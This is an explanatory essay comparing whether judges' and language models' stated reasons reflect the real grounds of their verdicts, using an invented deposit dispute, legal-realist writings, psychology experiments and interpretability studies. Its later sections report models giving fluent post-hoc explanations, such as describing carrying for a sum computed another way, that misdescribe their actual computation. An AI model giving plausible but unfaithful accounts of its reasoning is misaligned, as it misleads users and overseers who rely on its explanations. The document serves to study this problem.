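# Whether stated reasons reflect the real grounds of judicial and AI verdicts

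## What the real ground of a verdict is

Courts, tribunals and arbitrators settle disputes, and most of them give reasons. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also returns an outcome and an explanation when a user describes a dispute and asks who is right. The outcome is the verdict, and the considerations the decider offers in support of it are the stated reasons. Sometimes the stated reasons are not the ones that led to the verdict, though readers tend to assume they are. Lawyers have suspected this of judges since at least the American legal realists of the early twentieth century, and researchers have more recently come to suspect it of language models.

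The suspicion that a verdict's stated reasons are not its real grounds is hard to state precisely, because a reason that played no part in reaching a verdict can still be a good reason for it.

### The deposit dispute

In an invented case, a tenant moves out of a rented flat and asks for the deposit back. The landlord refuses because the living-room carpet has a stain that he says was not there when the tenancy began. The tenant says it was. Neither has much evidence, since the landlord never made a check-in inventory, the signed list of a flat's contents and their condition that landlords usually draw up when a tenant moves in. Under the applicable rules, a landlord who wants to keep a deposit has to prove the damage. Both sides send written statements to the decider, who might be a human adjudicator or a language model. The tenant's statement is polite, while the landlord's is rude about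 the tenant and a little rude to the decider. The decider orders the landlord to return the deposit "because there was no inventory".

When a decider rules for a tenant and cites a missing inventory as the reason, we can ask three separate questions. We can ask whether the missing inventory supports the ruling (justification), whether the decider believes what she wrote (sincerity), and whether the missing inventory had anything to do with how she ruled (operation).

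Philosophers of action draw similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which a person acts. A third kind only explains what the person did. In its example, a Chancellor (finance minister) introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. That reason is just as strong if the Chancellor is corrupt and her motivating reason is that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

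In the deposit dispute, each of the three can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the tenant admits in a statement to spilling wine on the carpet. An inventory would only have proved what the tenant now concedes, so its absence no longer supports ruling for the tenant. If a decider still follows the rule of thumb "no inventory, no deduction" and rules for the tenant because the inventory is missing, the reason she gives is honest and is her actual reason, but it is a bad one.

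Sincerity is harder to isolate, since people mostly act on reasons they believe. But picture a decider who finds the landlord's story about the stain convincing and thinks the fuss about inventories foolish. She also knows that the review panel above her reverses every award to a landlord who has none, and she does not want a reversal on her record. So she rules for the tenant and writes that without an inventory she cannot be satisfied that the stain was new. Under the rules that is a perfectly good reason. The missing inventory did produce the verdict, too: with a clear inventory on file she would have gone the other way. She just does not believe what she wrote. (For a language model this question may have no clear answer, since people disagree about whether such a system believes anything. The question of operation applies to it all the same.)

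Only operation fails when the missing inventory is a good reason and the decider honestly thinks she ruled on it, but the landlord's letter actually turned her against him. Had he kept a flawless inventory, she would have found another reason, perhaps the age of the carpet. A person can see a good reason for doing something and still do it for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but acts on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson used cases of this kind in an influential 1963 argument that the reason a person acted on differs from a reason she merely had because it caused the action.

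An operative reason is a consideration that helped to produce the verdict, whether or not the decider stated it. Philosophers usually want a narrower notion. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists "the agent's operative reason" as another name for a motivating reason, a consideration that the person herself takes to count in favour of the act. In that sense, Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, while his jealousy explains the killing but is not his reason for it. The landlord's rudeness may work more like the jealousy. The decider need never have thought "he is rude, so he should lose". If the letter soured her on everything else he said, it helped to produce the verdict, and a landlord who wants to know why he lost would want to know about it.

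Describing a verdict as having one ground is also a simplification. The missing inventory supports the tenant's case only in combination with the rule on who must prove what and the tenant's denial. A decider may also weigh evidence for the landlord, such as a photograph, and still rule against him. The photograph was then part of her thinking but not a reason for her verdict.

### Lying, self-deception and overdetermination

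A decider who knows that the letter settled the matter but writes "because there was no inventory" is lying. She is claiming that there was no inventory, that its absence favours the tenant, and that this is why she ruled for the tenant. The first two claims are true and she believes them, so only the third is a lie.

Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, defines a speaker as sincere in saying something if and only if she intends to say it and believes it. A slip of the pen that swaps "landlord" for "tenant" is neither sincere nor insincere, because the writer didn't intend it. The definition applies to one statement at a time, so a decider can meet it without revealing her real grounds. Suppose she drops the "because" and lists good arguments for the tenant, each of which she accepts. Every statement is sincere, but the landlord hasn't learnt what moved her. Schwartzman therefore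 treats candor as a separate and more demanding idea, which adds some duty of disclosure to sincerity. How much disclosure it requires is disputed. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, contrasts a narrow conception, on which a judge must not knowingly say what is false or misleading, with a broad one, on which she must also be forthright about weak points in her legal reasoning and perhaps about psychological influences on it. The useful sense for the question of real grounds lies between these two, and on it a candid judge states only reasons that she believes and relied on.

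Candor in that sense assumes that the judge knows what she relied on. Schwartzman addresses this problem in a footnote. He says that, strictly, sincerity depends on what a speaker thinks she believes, so a person who is wrong about her own mind can say something she does not "really" believe without being insincere. He then sets the complication aside, which is reasonable because his subject is what judges owe to the public. Anyone who asks what produced a verdict has to return to it, because a self-deceived decision-maker can be honest and still misinform her reader.

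Altman (1990), in *Beyond Candor*, suggests why judges might be prone to self-deception about their grounds. If a judge's self-esteem depends on believing that she follows the law, as she ought to, she has a motive to repress or deny whatever suggests otherwise. Altman offers this as a possibility, not a finding, and he does not think it all bad. A judge who believes that the law constrains her may act in ways that keep the belief comfortable, and so end up more constrained than a judge who sees herself more accurately. This kind of self-deception needs a motive, but a decider can also be wrong about her grounds simply because she cannot see clearly how she reached her conclusion. The word rationalization covers any reasons composed to support a verdict that the decider reached on other grounds, whether or not she is aware of it.

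A verdict is overdetermined when two or more considerations were each sufficient for it. This involves no error by the decider about their own reasons. Schwartzman imagines a judge who believes that two independent legal reasons each justify the same outcome and would prefer to rest the decision on the first. In the deposit dispute, the first reason might be that there was no inventory, and the second that the landlord missed the deadline for making a claim. A decider who relied on both and writes "because there was no inventory" has said something true, but the landlord will probably conclude that he would have won with an inventory. He could then make a careful inventory for the next tenancy and still lose because he missed the deadline again.

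The second sufficient reason can also be one that the decider would be embarrassed to state. Perhaps the missing inventory and the rude letter were each enough for her. Then the stated reason did influence the verdict, but so did an improper one, and removing either would leave the verdict unchanged. The natural way to check the stated reason is to ask whether the tenant would still have won if there had been an inventory. That check is misleading here, because the answer is yes even though the missing inventory mattered.

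### Faithfulness and plausibility

Computer scientists who try to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems ran into the same problem. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about programs that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the output.

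A stated reason can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. "Because there was no inventory" is plausible whatever drove the decision. "Because of the exclamation marks in the landlord's letter" might be faithful, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation, let alone a justification. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one component makes the prediction and another, trained on explanations written by people, writes an explanation to go with it. The second component learns to write what people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the first component did.

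They argue that human readers therefore cannot measure faithfulness by judging how good an explanation seems, or by showing that it is useful. They imagine a program that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights never reflected the program's reasoning.

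The danger they single out is that a judge will see a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and take the explanation to be how the program reached the prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, since a clumsy one would at least put the judge on guard. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, repeat the warning for programs that classify human-rights cases, saying that an unfaithful explanation can make biased or arbitrary reasoning look principled. The explanations in their study are scores that mark which words mattered most. Reasons in fluent prose are easier to follow, so the problem is probably worse for them.

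Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation shortens and simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find a case where the two don't match. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. The same applies to people's explanations. If a decision rested mostly on the inventory and slightly on the rude letter, an explanation that mentions only the inventory is mostly faithful. Whether that is good enough depends on what the reader wants it for.

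### How models and courts produce their reasons

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the deposit dispute, it produces both the verdict, "tenant", and the reason, "because there was no inventory", in this way. No separate part of the program first decides the case and then uses a record of that decision to explain it. Training made the stated reason fluent, but did not necessarily make it an accurate account of why the model produced "tenant".

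Whether a model's stated reasons can influence its verdict therefore depends on which it writes first. Sun (2026) sets out the possibilities in symbols in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Here x is the case file and y is the verdict. If the verdict comes first, the model draws y from the distribution p(y | x) and then draws a post-hoc explanation z from p(z | x, y). The verdict is fixed before the model writes z, so z cannot have influenced it, although z may still correctly describe what did. If the model first writes out its reasoning r, called a chain of thought, it draws r from p(r | x) and then y from p(y | x, r). The model now computes the verdict from text that includes r, so a different r can lead to a different y, but need not. The model may already have been set to answer "tenant" once it had processed the landlord's letter,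 and Sun notes that a coherent chain of thought can still rationalize an answer after the fact. A model can also reason, answer, and then write a tidy statement of reasons for the parties, and that statement is post-hoc however much reasoning came before it.

A judicial opinion is the written explanation of a court's ruling, and it sets out how the facts and legal principles lead to the result. A judge who sits alone is responsible for her own opinion. Appeal courts usually sit in panels, where more than half the judges must agree to an opinion for it to count as the court's, and a judge who accepts the result but not the reasoning can write a separate concurring opinion. Schwartzman imagines a judge, J, who must write for a panel of three that agrees on the outcome but disagrees about why. J's opinion may not give the grounds on which the other two voted. In the United States, judges also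 employ law clerks, typically recent law graduates, to research cases and draft opinions, so the person who writes the reasons is often not the person who made the decision. If the clerk starts work after the judge has made up her mind, the opinion is roughly like a post-hoc explanation of a model's answer, except that the judge can still change her vote when she reads the draft.

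## Why judges' stated reasons are doubted

A traditional judicial opinion reads like a deduction. The judge states a rule of law, finds the facts and applies the rule to them to reach a result. In the 1920s and 1930s the legal realists, a loose group of American lawyers, law professors and judges, argued that judges seldom think in that order. Psychologists have since given the argument some experimental support and also complicated it.

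### The realists' account

According to *The Judgment Intuitive* (Hutcheson, 1929), the law professor Max Radin argued in a 1925 article that a judge hears the case, feels that it ought to come out a certain way, and then looks for a legal category that will produce that result. On this account, what feels right depends on the judge's training, experience and general outlook, and the judge's struggle is to state acceptable reasons afterwards.

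Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years on the bench, said he worked this way himself. In difficult cases he read everything, brooded over it and waited for a "hunch", an "intuitive flash of understanding" that connected the question with the answer. In one patent case the parties disagreed about whether a device was a real invention or only a mechanical improvement, and Hutcheson announced in court that he would give his mind a chance to "hunch it out". His hunch favoured the patent, and he then wrote an opinion so full of legal language that it satisfied even the lawyer who had no patience with hunches. He distinguishes the judgment from the "apologia" for it, the opinion in which the judge explains or excuses the decision.

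Hutcheson confessed to less than readers might assume. He decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb, and in hard ones the hunch came only after he had studied the briefs, the authorities and the record. An adjudicator who has handled hundreds of deposit disputes might open a file, see that there is no inventory, and feel at once that the tenant should win. If she later cites the missing inventory as her reason, she will be giving a real ground of her decision, because it produced the feeling. Ralli's *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (2025) likewise treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads good practitioners to the right path.

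Hutcheson's account suggests, if we believe him, that judges often can't tell how they reached a result. He writes that once the judge has decided, the way there "becomes wholly lost to view". He compares the judge to an inventor who cannot explain his own invention. He also recalls judges whose judgments were sound, though higher courts hardly ever affirmed them for the reasons the judges gave.

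Frank (1949) makes the most sweeping version of the realist case in *Law and the Modern Mind*, first published in 1930. He argues that people ordinarily begin with a vague conclusion and then look for premises to support it. He reasons that putting on a robe is unlikely to change how judges think, so in most cases they must work backwards too, although their opinions show no trace of it. He quotes a private letter from James Kent, a celebrated American judge of a century earlier, describing how he decided cases. Kent first mastered the facts, then saw where justice lay, and only then searched the authorities, where he "almost always found principles suited to my view of the case".

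A letter and a confession are thin evidence about judges in general, and inferring how judges reason from how people reason assumes that legal training makes little difference. Frank's better evidence is a comparison he takes from a Professor Tulin. A drunk driver runs someone over while speeding and severely injures him, and the prosecutor charges assault with intent to kill. Courts in some states, such as Iowa, held that this crime requires an actual purpose to cause death, which left only the lesser crime of reckless driving. Courts in other states, such as Georgia, held that reckless disregard for life amounts to intent. In their opinions, the courts appear to disagree about the meaning of intent, but the penalty for reckless driving was mild in Georgia and could be stiff in Iowa. By reading assault with intent to kill broadly in Georgia and narrowly in Iowa, the courts gave drunk drivers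 much the same punishment in both states. Frank infers that they started from the punishment they thought adequate. The inference is plausible, though a pattern across states is only indirect evidence of how any one judge reasoned.

Frank was mainly interested in trial courts, where the judge has to decide which witnesses to believe. He thought a judge might react, without knowing it, to a cough, a twang, a beard or blonde hair, and that the reaction could affect what the judge heard and later remembered. If the adjudicator in the deposit dispute writes "I accept the tenant's evidence", nobody can tell whether such a reaction influenced that finding. An appeal court reads only a transcript and will seldom find out. Frank offered no measurements of these biases and thought a moment's reflection made them obvious.

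### Early hunches and flexible law

The realists made two claims that readers tend to treat as one. The first is that judges arrive at a result before finding the legal reasons for it. The second is that in many disputes, the rules, the past cases and the accepted ways of reading them will support either result.

The best-known evidence that the law is flexible comes from the Columbia law professor Karl Llewellyn. His *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (1950) lists 28 pairs of opposing canons, or maxims for interpreting statutes, in two columns headed "Thrust" and "Parry". One canon requires a court to apply plain language as it stands, but its counterpart allows an exception when doing so would lead to absurd consequences or thwart the statute's purpose. Under another, a statute that mentions one thing excludes all others, but the counterpart allows the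 court to treat the things mentioned as mere examples. Courts have just as much latitude with past cases. A court may read an earlier case as settling only what was strictly necessary to its result, or as settling the whole rule on which the earlier court chose to rest its decision. In the opinions that one good state court issued on a single day, Llewellyn counted 26 different ways of handling its own past cases, all of which he considered correct.

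He also thought that a lawyer who wants a court to adopt a canon has to justify the proposed reading on other grounds, chiefly by showing that it makes good sense of the situation. If he is right, the canon cited in the opinion is rarely what persuaded the court.

A judge's early hunch does not show that the law is flexible. A schoolchild may guess that 17 times 6 is 102 before working it out, but arithmetic still permits only one answer. A judge may feel at once that the landlord should win, then discover a rule that bars his claim. Frank writes that someone who can find no acceptable premises for a conclusion will drop it and seek another, "unless he is arbitrary or mad". Kent admitted that a technical rule might occasionally hinder him. Nor does flexible law show that judges start from hunches. A judge who sees that the canons support either reading could keep an open mind, compare the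 readings slowly and pick the one with the better consequences.

Realists claim that judges have an early feeling about who should win, and that the law leaves room to act on it. The difference between these claims affects what a reader can learn from an opinion. Suppose an adjudicator first feels that the tenant should win, then checks whether the law allows it, and would have given up the idea if the landlord had produced an inventory. The missing inventory was an operative reason because the verdict depended on it, even though she considered it second. Now suppose the rules would have given her a respectable argument for the tenant whatever the landlord had done. The landlord would then learn almost nothing from her argument about why he lost. Stated reasons are therefore most doubtful when both realist claims are true.

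Llewellyn's table makes judges' room for choice look larger than he believed it was. Many of the parries are exceptions that apply only under certain conditions, and a court cannot call every result absurd. He insists that the techniques are proper only when a court uses them to reach what it honestly sees as the sensible result, and he accepts that judges sometimes conclude that the law will not allow that result. He estimates that in about six out of ten appealed cases, the court sees the sensible result so clearly that lining up the authorities is almost automatic. This offers limited reassurance, because on his account the court's view of the sensible result makes the authorities line up. But he was writing about appeals, and people seldom pay for an appeal when the law is plainly against them. Ordinary disputes probably leave less room for choice.

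### Discovery and justification

The standard reply to the realists comes from the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom, in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). He distinguishes the process of discovery, by which a judge reaches a result, from the process of justification, by which she shows that the result is right. Philosophers of science had already made the same distinction. Wasserstrom imagines a scientist who finds a cancer vaccine by writing chemical formulas on slips of paper and pulling one out of a hat. Trials can still show whether the vaccine works. Similarly, a judge may get the idea for a verdict from a hunch and still be able to justify it by the rules of law. On this view, the realists described how judges discover their verdicts but were wrong to think that this discredited the justifications.

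Wasserstrom's distinction is a good defence of the verdict, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons explain why the adjudicator reached it. A landlord who asks whether he ought to have lost needs to know whether the missing inventory supports the tenant's claim, and the answer doesn't depend on what the adjudicator was thinking. However, an opinion usually also claims that the adjudicator ruled for the tenant *because* there was no inventory. Wasserstrom's scientist can publish the trial results and admit that the formula came out of a hat. An adjudicator who ruled against the landlord because of his rude letter, and then wrote that the missing inventory had decided the matter, is more like a scientist who publishes sound trial results but falsely claims that they led him to the formula.

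If the law is flexible, an opinion can justify a verdict without fully explaining it. Suppose an adjudicator rules for a tenant but could have written an equally good opinion for the landlord. Her opinion shows that the verdict was permissible, but something else must have led her to choose it, and the landlord might reasonably want to know what that was.

Discovery and justification are also sometimes not really separate. A judge who seriously tests her hunch against the law, and would abandon it if it failed, is still deciding while she looks for reasons. Finding out how often judges do this requires evidence about their behaviour, which the philosophical distinction doesn't provide.

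### Private whim or recurring pattern

If the rules leave a choice open, something else has to settle it. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, has argued since the 1990s that the legal realists' central claim was that judges respond mainly to the underlying facts of a case rather than to the legal rules. On his reading, most realists thought judges do so in regular ways, because judges who share a training and a profession tend to react alike to the same kind of situation. Frank's examples of beards and coughs lend support to the caricature of realism, in which the judge's digestion decides the case, but Leiter treats Frank's emphasis on the individual judge's personality as a minority view within the movement.

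In an example Leiter uses, the realist Herman Oliphant looked in 1928 at cases about promises not to compete. Courts tended to enforce the promise when the seller of a business made it to the buyer, but not when an employee promised not to compete with an employer after leaving. The opinions did not rest on this difference, but Oliphant thought it explained the results better than the rules the judges cited. Tulin's drunk-driving cases fit the same reading, as does Llewellyn's distinction between a court's sense of the type of situation and its sense of the particular quarrel in front of it. Llewellyn thought it dangerous for a court to respond mainly to the particular quarrel, because personalities and accidental sympathies then influence the decision.

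Two adjudicators in the deposit dispute could write the same sentence about the missing inventory but leave out different reasons. One thinks professional landlords should bear the risk of their own poor records, while the other dislikes this landlord. Both opinions are incomplete, but the first adjudicator has omitted a policy she could defend in public, and a lawyer who studied her past cases could probably have predicted the result. Evidence that the stated reasons are incomplete is therefore not evidence that the real grounds were improper.

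Frank was unconvinced by the search for patterns. In a preface added to later printings, he complains that the "rule skeptics", his name for those who look for patterns, study mostly the upper courts, which take the facts as the trial court found them. In a trial, the outcome may depend entirely on whom the judge believes, and he thought the biases there were too individual to form a pattern. Both sides could be right about the courts they studied, but neither had the data to say how much of any verdict comes from shared reactions and how much from personal ones.

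### What people know about their own reasons

The realists relied heavily on judges who said they had noticed themselves following hunches. Another judge might sincerely say that she followed only the law. How reliable her statement is depends on whether people can observe what causes their own decisions.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot identify the real reasons for their judgments. In one study they reported, passers-by at a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, chose the best and explained why. Of the 52 participants, almost four times as many chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

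Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by drawing on common beliefs about what leads a person to make such a choice, rather than by looking inward. Part of the evidence was that outsiders who had only read or heard a description of a situation tended to name the same influences as the people who had been in it. If judges explain their decisions this way, they are likely to say they applied the law, because that is the common belief about why judges decide as they do.

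Critics have attacked both the experiment and the conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers could see such effects only by comparing many people, whereas each participant saw a single arrangement and had nothing to compare it with. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may not have been the immediate cause of the choice. Perhaps people inspected the stockings from left to right and preferred each pair to the one before as long as it seemed no worse. They would then have been comparing quality, as they said, and the position effect would be a by-product. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to at the moment, and go wrong mostly when someone asks them afterwards why they did something. That limits the original claim but does little to remove the doubt about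 judges, because a written opinion is mostly an after-the-fact explanation of why the judge reached a decision.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained the choice as usual, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Researchers call this effect choice blindness. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a similar trick on 160 people who had filled in a survey of moral opinions, reversing the meaning of two of the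 statements. About 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give specific, fluent reasons for a choice they never made, but not that reasons for ordinary choices are usually invented. Someone who has forgotten a minor preference may make up an explanation, while someone who remembers the choice may report it accurately. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013 and had an interviewer help some participants recall, step by step, how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. A judge also spends much longer on a case than anyone spends on a pair of photographs, and would surely notice if someone reversed the verdict. Still, readers of an opinion cannot take its detail and conviction as signs that the judge is reporting her real reasons.

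### Coherence-based reasoning

In *A Third View of the Black Box* (2004), Dan Simon, a law professor and psychologist, argues that many legal decisions fit neither the view that reasons produce the verdict nor the view that they follow it. In what he calls coherence-based reasoning, the facts and premises shape the conclusion, and the emerging conclusion also changes how the decider sees those facts and premises.

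The theory borrows its mechanism from computer models of perception, which *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) applies to verdicts. Each proposition in the case is a unit in a network, and its activation represents how strongly the decider accepts it. Links between propositions that support each other raise the activation of both, and links between rivals lower it. Because the links run both ways, support can flow from an argument to a verdict and back. The program adjusts the activation levels repeatedly until they settle.

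In the deposit dispute, this process might begin with the adjudicator unsure whether the stain is new, whether the tenant is honest and how much a missing inventory should matter. Something small, perhaps the tenant's polite letter, makes a ruling for the tenant seem slightly more attractive. If the tenant should win, then the stain was probably old and inventories are probably important, so she becomes a little more confident of both. That makes the ruling more attractive still and the landlord's arguments less convincing. By the time her views settle, she sees the case as clear rather than balanced, and the missing inventory seems a much stronger reason than it did when she opened the file.

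Holyoak and Simon tested the idea on students in Los Angeles with an invented lawsuit. A software company, Quest, sues an investor named Smith for libel after he posts a gloomy message about it online and the company collapses. Each side makes six arguments, on matters ranging from Smith's motives to whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Before hearing of the case, the students rated the ideas behind these arguments in unrelated settings. Then they read the file, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 ruled for Quest and 22 for Smith, so the case was close. Yet three-quarters of them chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale, and their ratings had shifted to favour the side they ruled for.

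This could have been rationalization after the verdict. To test this, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, added ratings between the reading and the verdict. In the first of three experiments, they told students to hold off deciding until another judge had ruled in a similar case. In the second, students believed they were only memorizing the arguments, and the researchers didn't mention judging until later. In the third, some students expected to judge, some to receive more information and some to explain the arguments to another student. The table gives the gap between the average ratings of students who eventually ruled for Quest and those of students who ruled for Smith, on a scale from −5 to 5.

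| Initial task | Students recruited | Gap before the case | Gap after reading it | Gap after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, but delay the decision | 50 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorize the arguments | 125 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Judge, await more information or prepare to explain | 166 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Most of the movement came before the verdict, even among students who did not yet know that they would have to give one. In the first experiment it made no difference whether the researchers asked which way a student was leaning before or after the student rated the arguments. (The figures leave out the 17 students whose final verdict differed from their earlier leaning.)

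This gap is not very surprising, since anyone who finds Quest's arguments better will tend to rule for Quest. The stronger evidence is that opinions on unrelated points began to move together. Before students read the case, their views on whether the internet resembles a newspaper had little to do with their views of an investor's motives. Afterwards, almost all such views were positively correlated. Simon and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is near 0 when answers are unrelated and approaches 1 when they all go together. In the first experiment, it rose from −0.25 before the case to 0.74 before the verdict and 0.80 after it. In the earlier work, Holyoak and Simon had also changed the information bearing on just one of the twelve arguments. More students then ruled for the side it favoured, and their views of the other arguments shifted in the same direction,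 although those arguments had little or nothing to do with the one that had changed. Someone who was simply adding up the arguments would have no obvious reason to change their views of the others.

The participants were students who played judge for about half an hour, in a dispute the researchers had designed to be ambiguous. Trained judges may resist the effect better, and experiments on judges offer some evidence on this. A clear rule would also leave less room for the effect. Simon thinks it is serious enough in real trials to cause systematic errors, and *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) extends the account well beyond law. *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning*, a 2016 blog post from the Cultural Cognition Project, describes the process as a rolling form of confirmation bias, in which the decider treats early evidence fairly evenly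 but becomes less even-handed as one outcome gains support.

If this is roughly how judges think, a reason can be sincerely stated, and can have influenced the ruling, yet still mislead. The missing inventory helped produce the ruling for the tenant, but it also came to seem more important as the judge moved towards that ruling. An opinion in which every point favours the winner may honestly report how the case looked to the judge at the end. She may not be able to report how it looked at the beginning, because her memory may have shifted too. When Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall their original ratings, the students remembered positions closer to the ones they had come to hold.

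## Why language models' stated reasons are doubted

Doubts about judges' stated reasons rest on how people think, so they do not automatically apply to language models. A model's stated reasons are doubtful because most of its computation never appears as text, and because its training rewards good answers and convincing prose far more directly than accurate descriptions of itself.

### Computation that never reaches the page

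A model computes its next token through a stack of layers, each with many components that process long lists of numbers in parallel. Readers see only the selected token. In the deposit dispute, the missing inventory, the landlord's rude letter and even the order of the two statements might each raise the probability of "tenant" by a separate route. A written explanation presents its points one at a time and usually follows a single route.

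Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, consider the mismatch between a model's parallel processing and its step-by-step account a cause of unfaithful explanations. In their example of a model dividing 24 by 3, the explanation might go through the steps of long division while different parts of the model simultaneously recognise a memorised fact, find 24 in the eight times table and compute the quotient. Much of the evidence for such parallel processing comes from small models, and Barez and colleagues admit that it may not transfer perfectly to larger ones. They still expect the mismatch to persist because large and small models share the same basic design.

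Several processes inside a model can also produce the same answer, and when researchers block one, another sometimes takes over. Such an answer is overdetermined, so an explanation that names only one process can be accurate but misleading.

A language model can also plan a word before writing the text that leads to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) observed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot, and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had begun the second line, they found internal activity that represented "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing that activity at the line break changed how the line was likely to end, while suppressing it at other points had no effect. They found such planning in only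 about half of the poems they examined, and choosing a rhyme is different from reaching a verdict. But a model that can choose the end of a line before writing the rest could presumably choose a verdict, such as "tenant", before writing its first reason.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The best-known case of a model misdescribing its own computation involves simple arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues studied it with a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a more readable substitute to reproduce part of the model's internal activity. The substitute's units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers then map which features influenced which others in producing a particular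 output and discard the weak connections.

For 36 + 59, the map showed two parallel routes. In one, which was approximate, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which dealt only with the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

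The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the map contained no such procedure. The researchers traced the answer again within this conversation to check that the wording had not changed how the model did the sum, and found that it had used the same features.

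The model's explanation was partly right, since both accounts include adding the 6 and the 9. But it described carrying instead of the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It developed the two routes as training adjusted its internal connections to produce correct sums. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying.

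This conjecture is reasonable, but the trace doesn't establish it. The researchers worked back from the "95", so their map covers how the model reached the answer, not why it later wrote about carrying. The map also describes the substitute, which matches the real model imperfectly. The researchers can measure how much the two differ but can't interpret the difference. The substitute also uses the real model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between parts of the text, and the map doesn't explain where those patterns came from. Lindsey and colleagues say they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, that they publish the successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method misses so much, it can't completely rule out a carrying step somewhere else.

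The researchers check that a map describes the real model by altering the model and seeing whether its output changes as the map predicts. They tested the 6-plus-9 feature in an unexpected setting, an academic citation. The model had to supply the year for volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, which means adding 36 to 1959, and it correctly gave 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model gave 1998. This shows that the feature affects the model's output, even if the map is incomplete.

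A model's explanation can also be roughly accurate. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It answered "visual disturbances" and then wrote that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Although the prompt had not used the word, the trace contained features for preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. The model wrote its explanation after its answer, as it did with the sum, but this time it named something that had helped produce the answer. Only the intervention could show that the explanation was accurate, because it read like a false one.

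### Explanations learned from people

If a model learns to explain by imitation, its explanations will tend to repeat what people usually say about such cases. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices in much the same way, from common beliefs about what leads someone to choose. A model trained on thousands of tenancy decisions has encountered the phrase "because there was no inventory" many times and "because his letter annoyed me" almost never. It could write the usual sentence whether the missing inventory or the letter had led it to favour the tenant.

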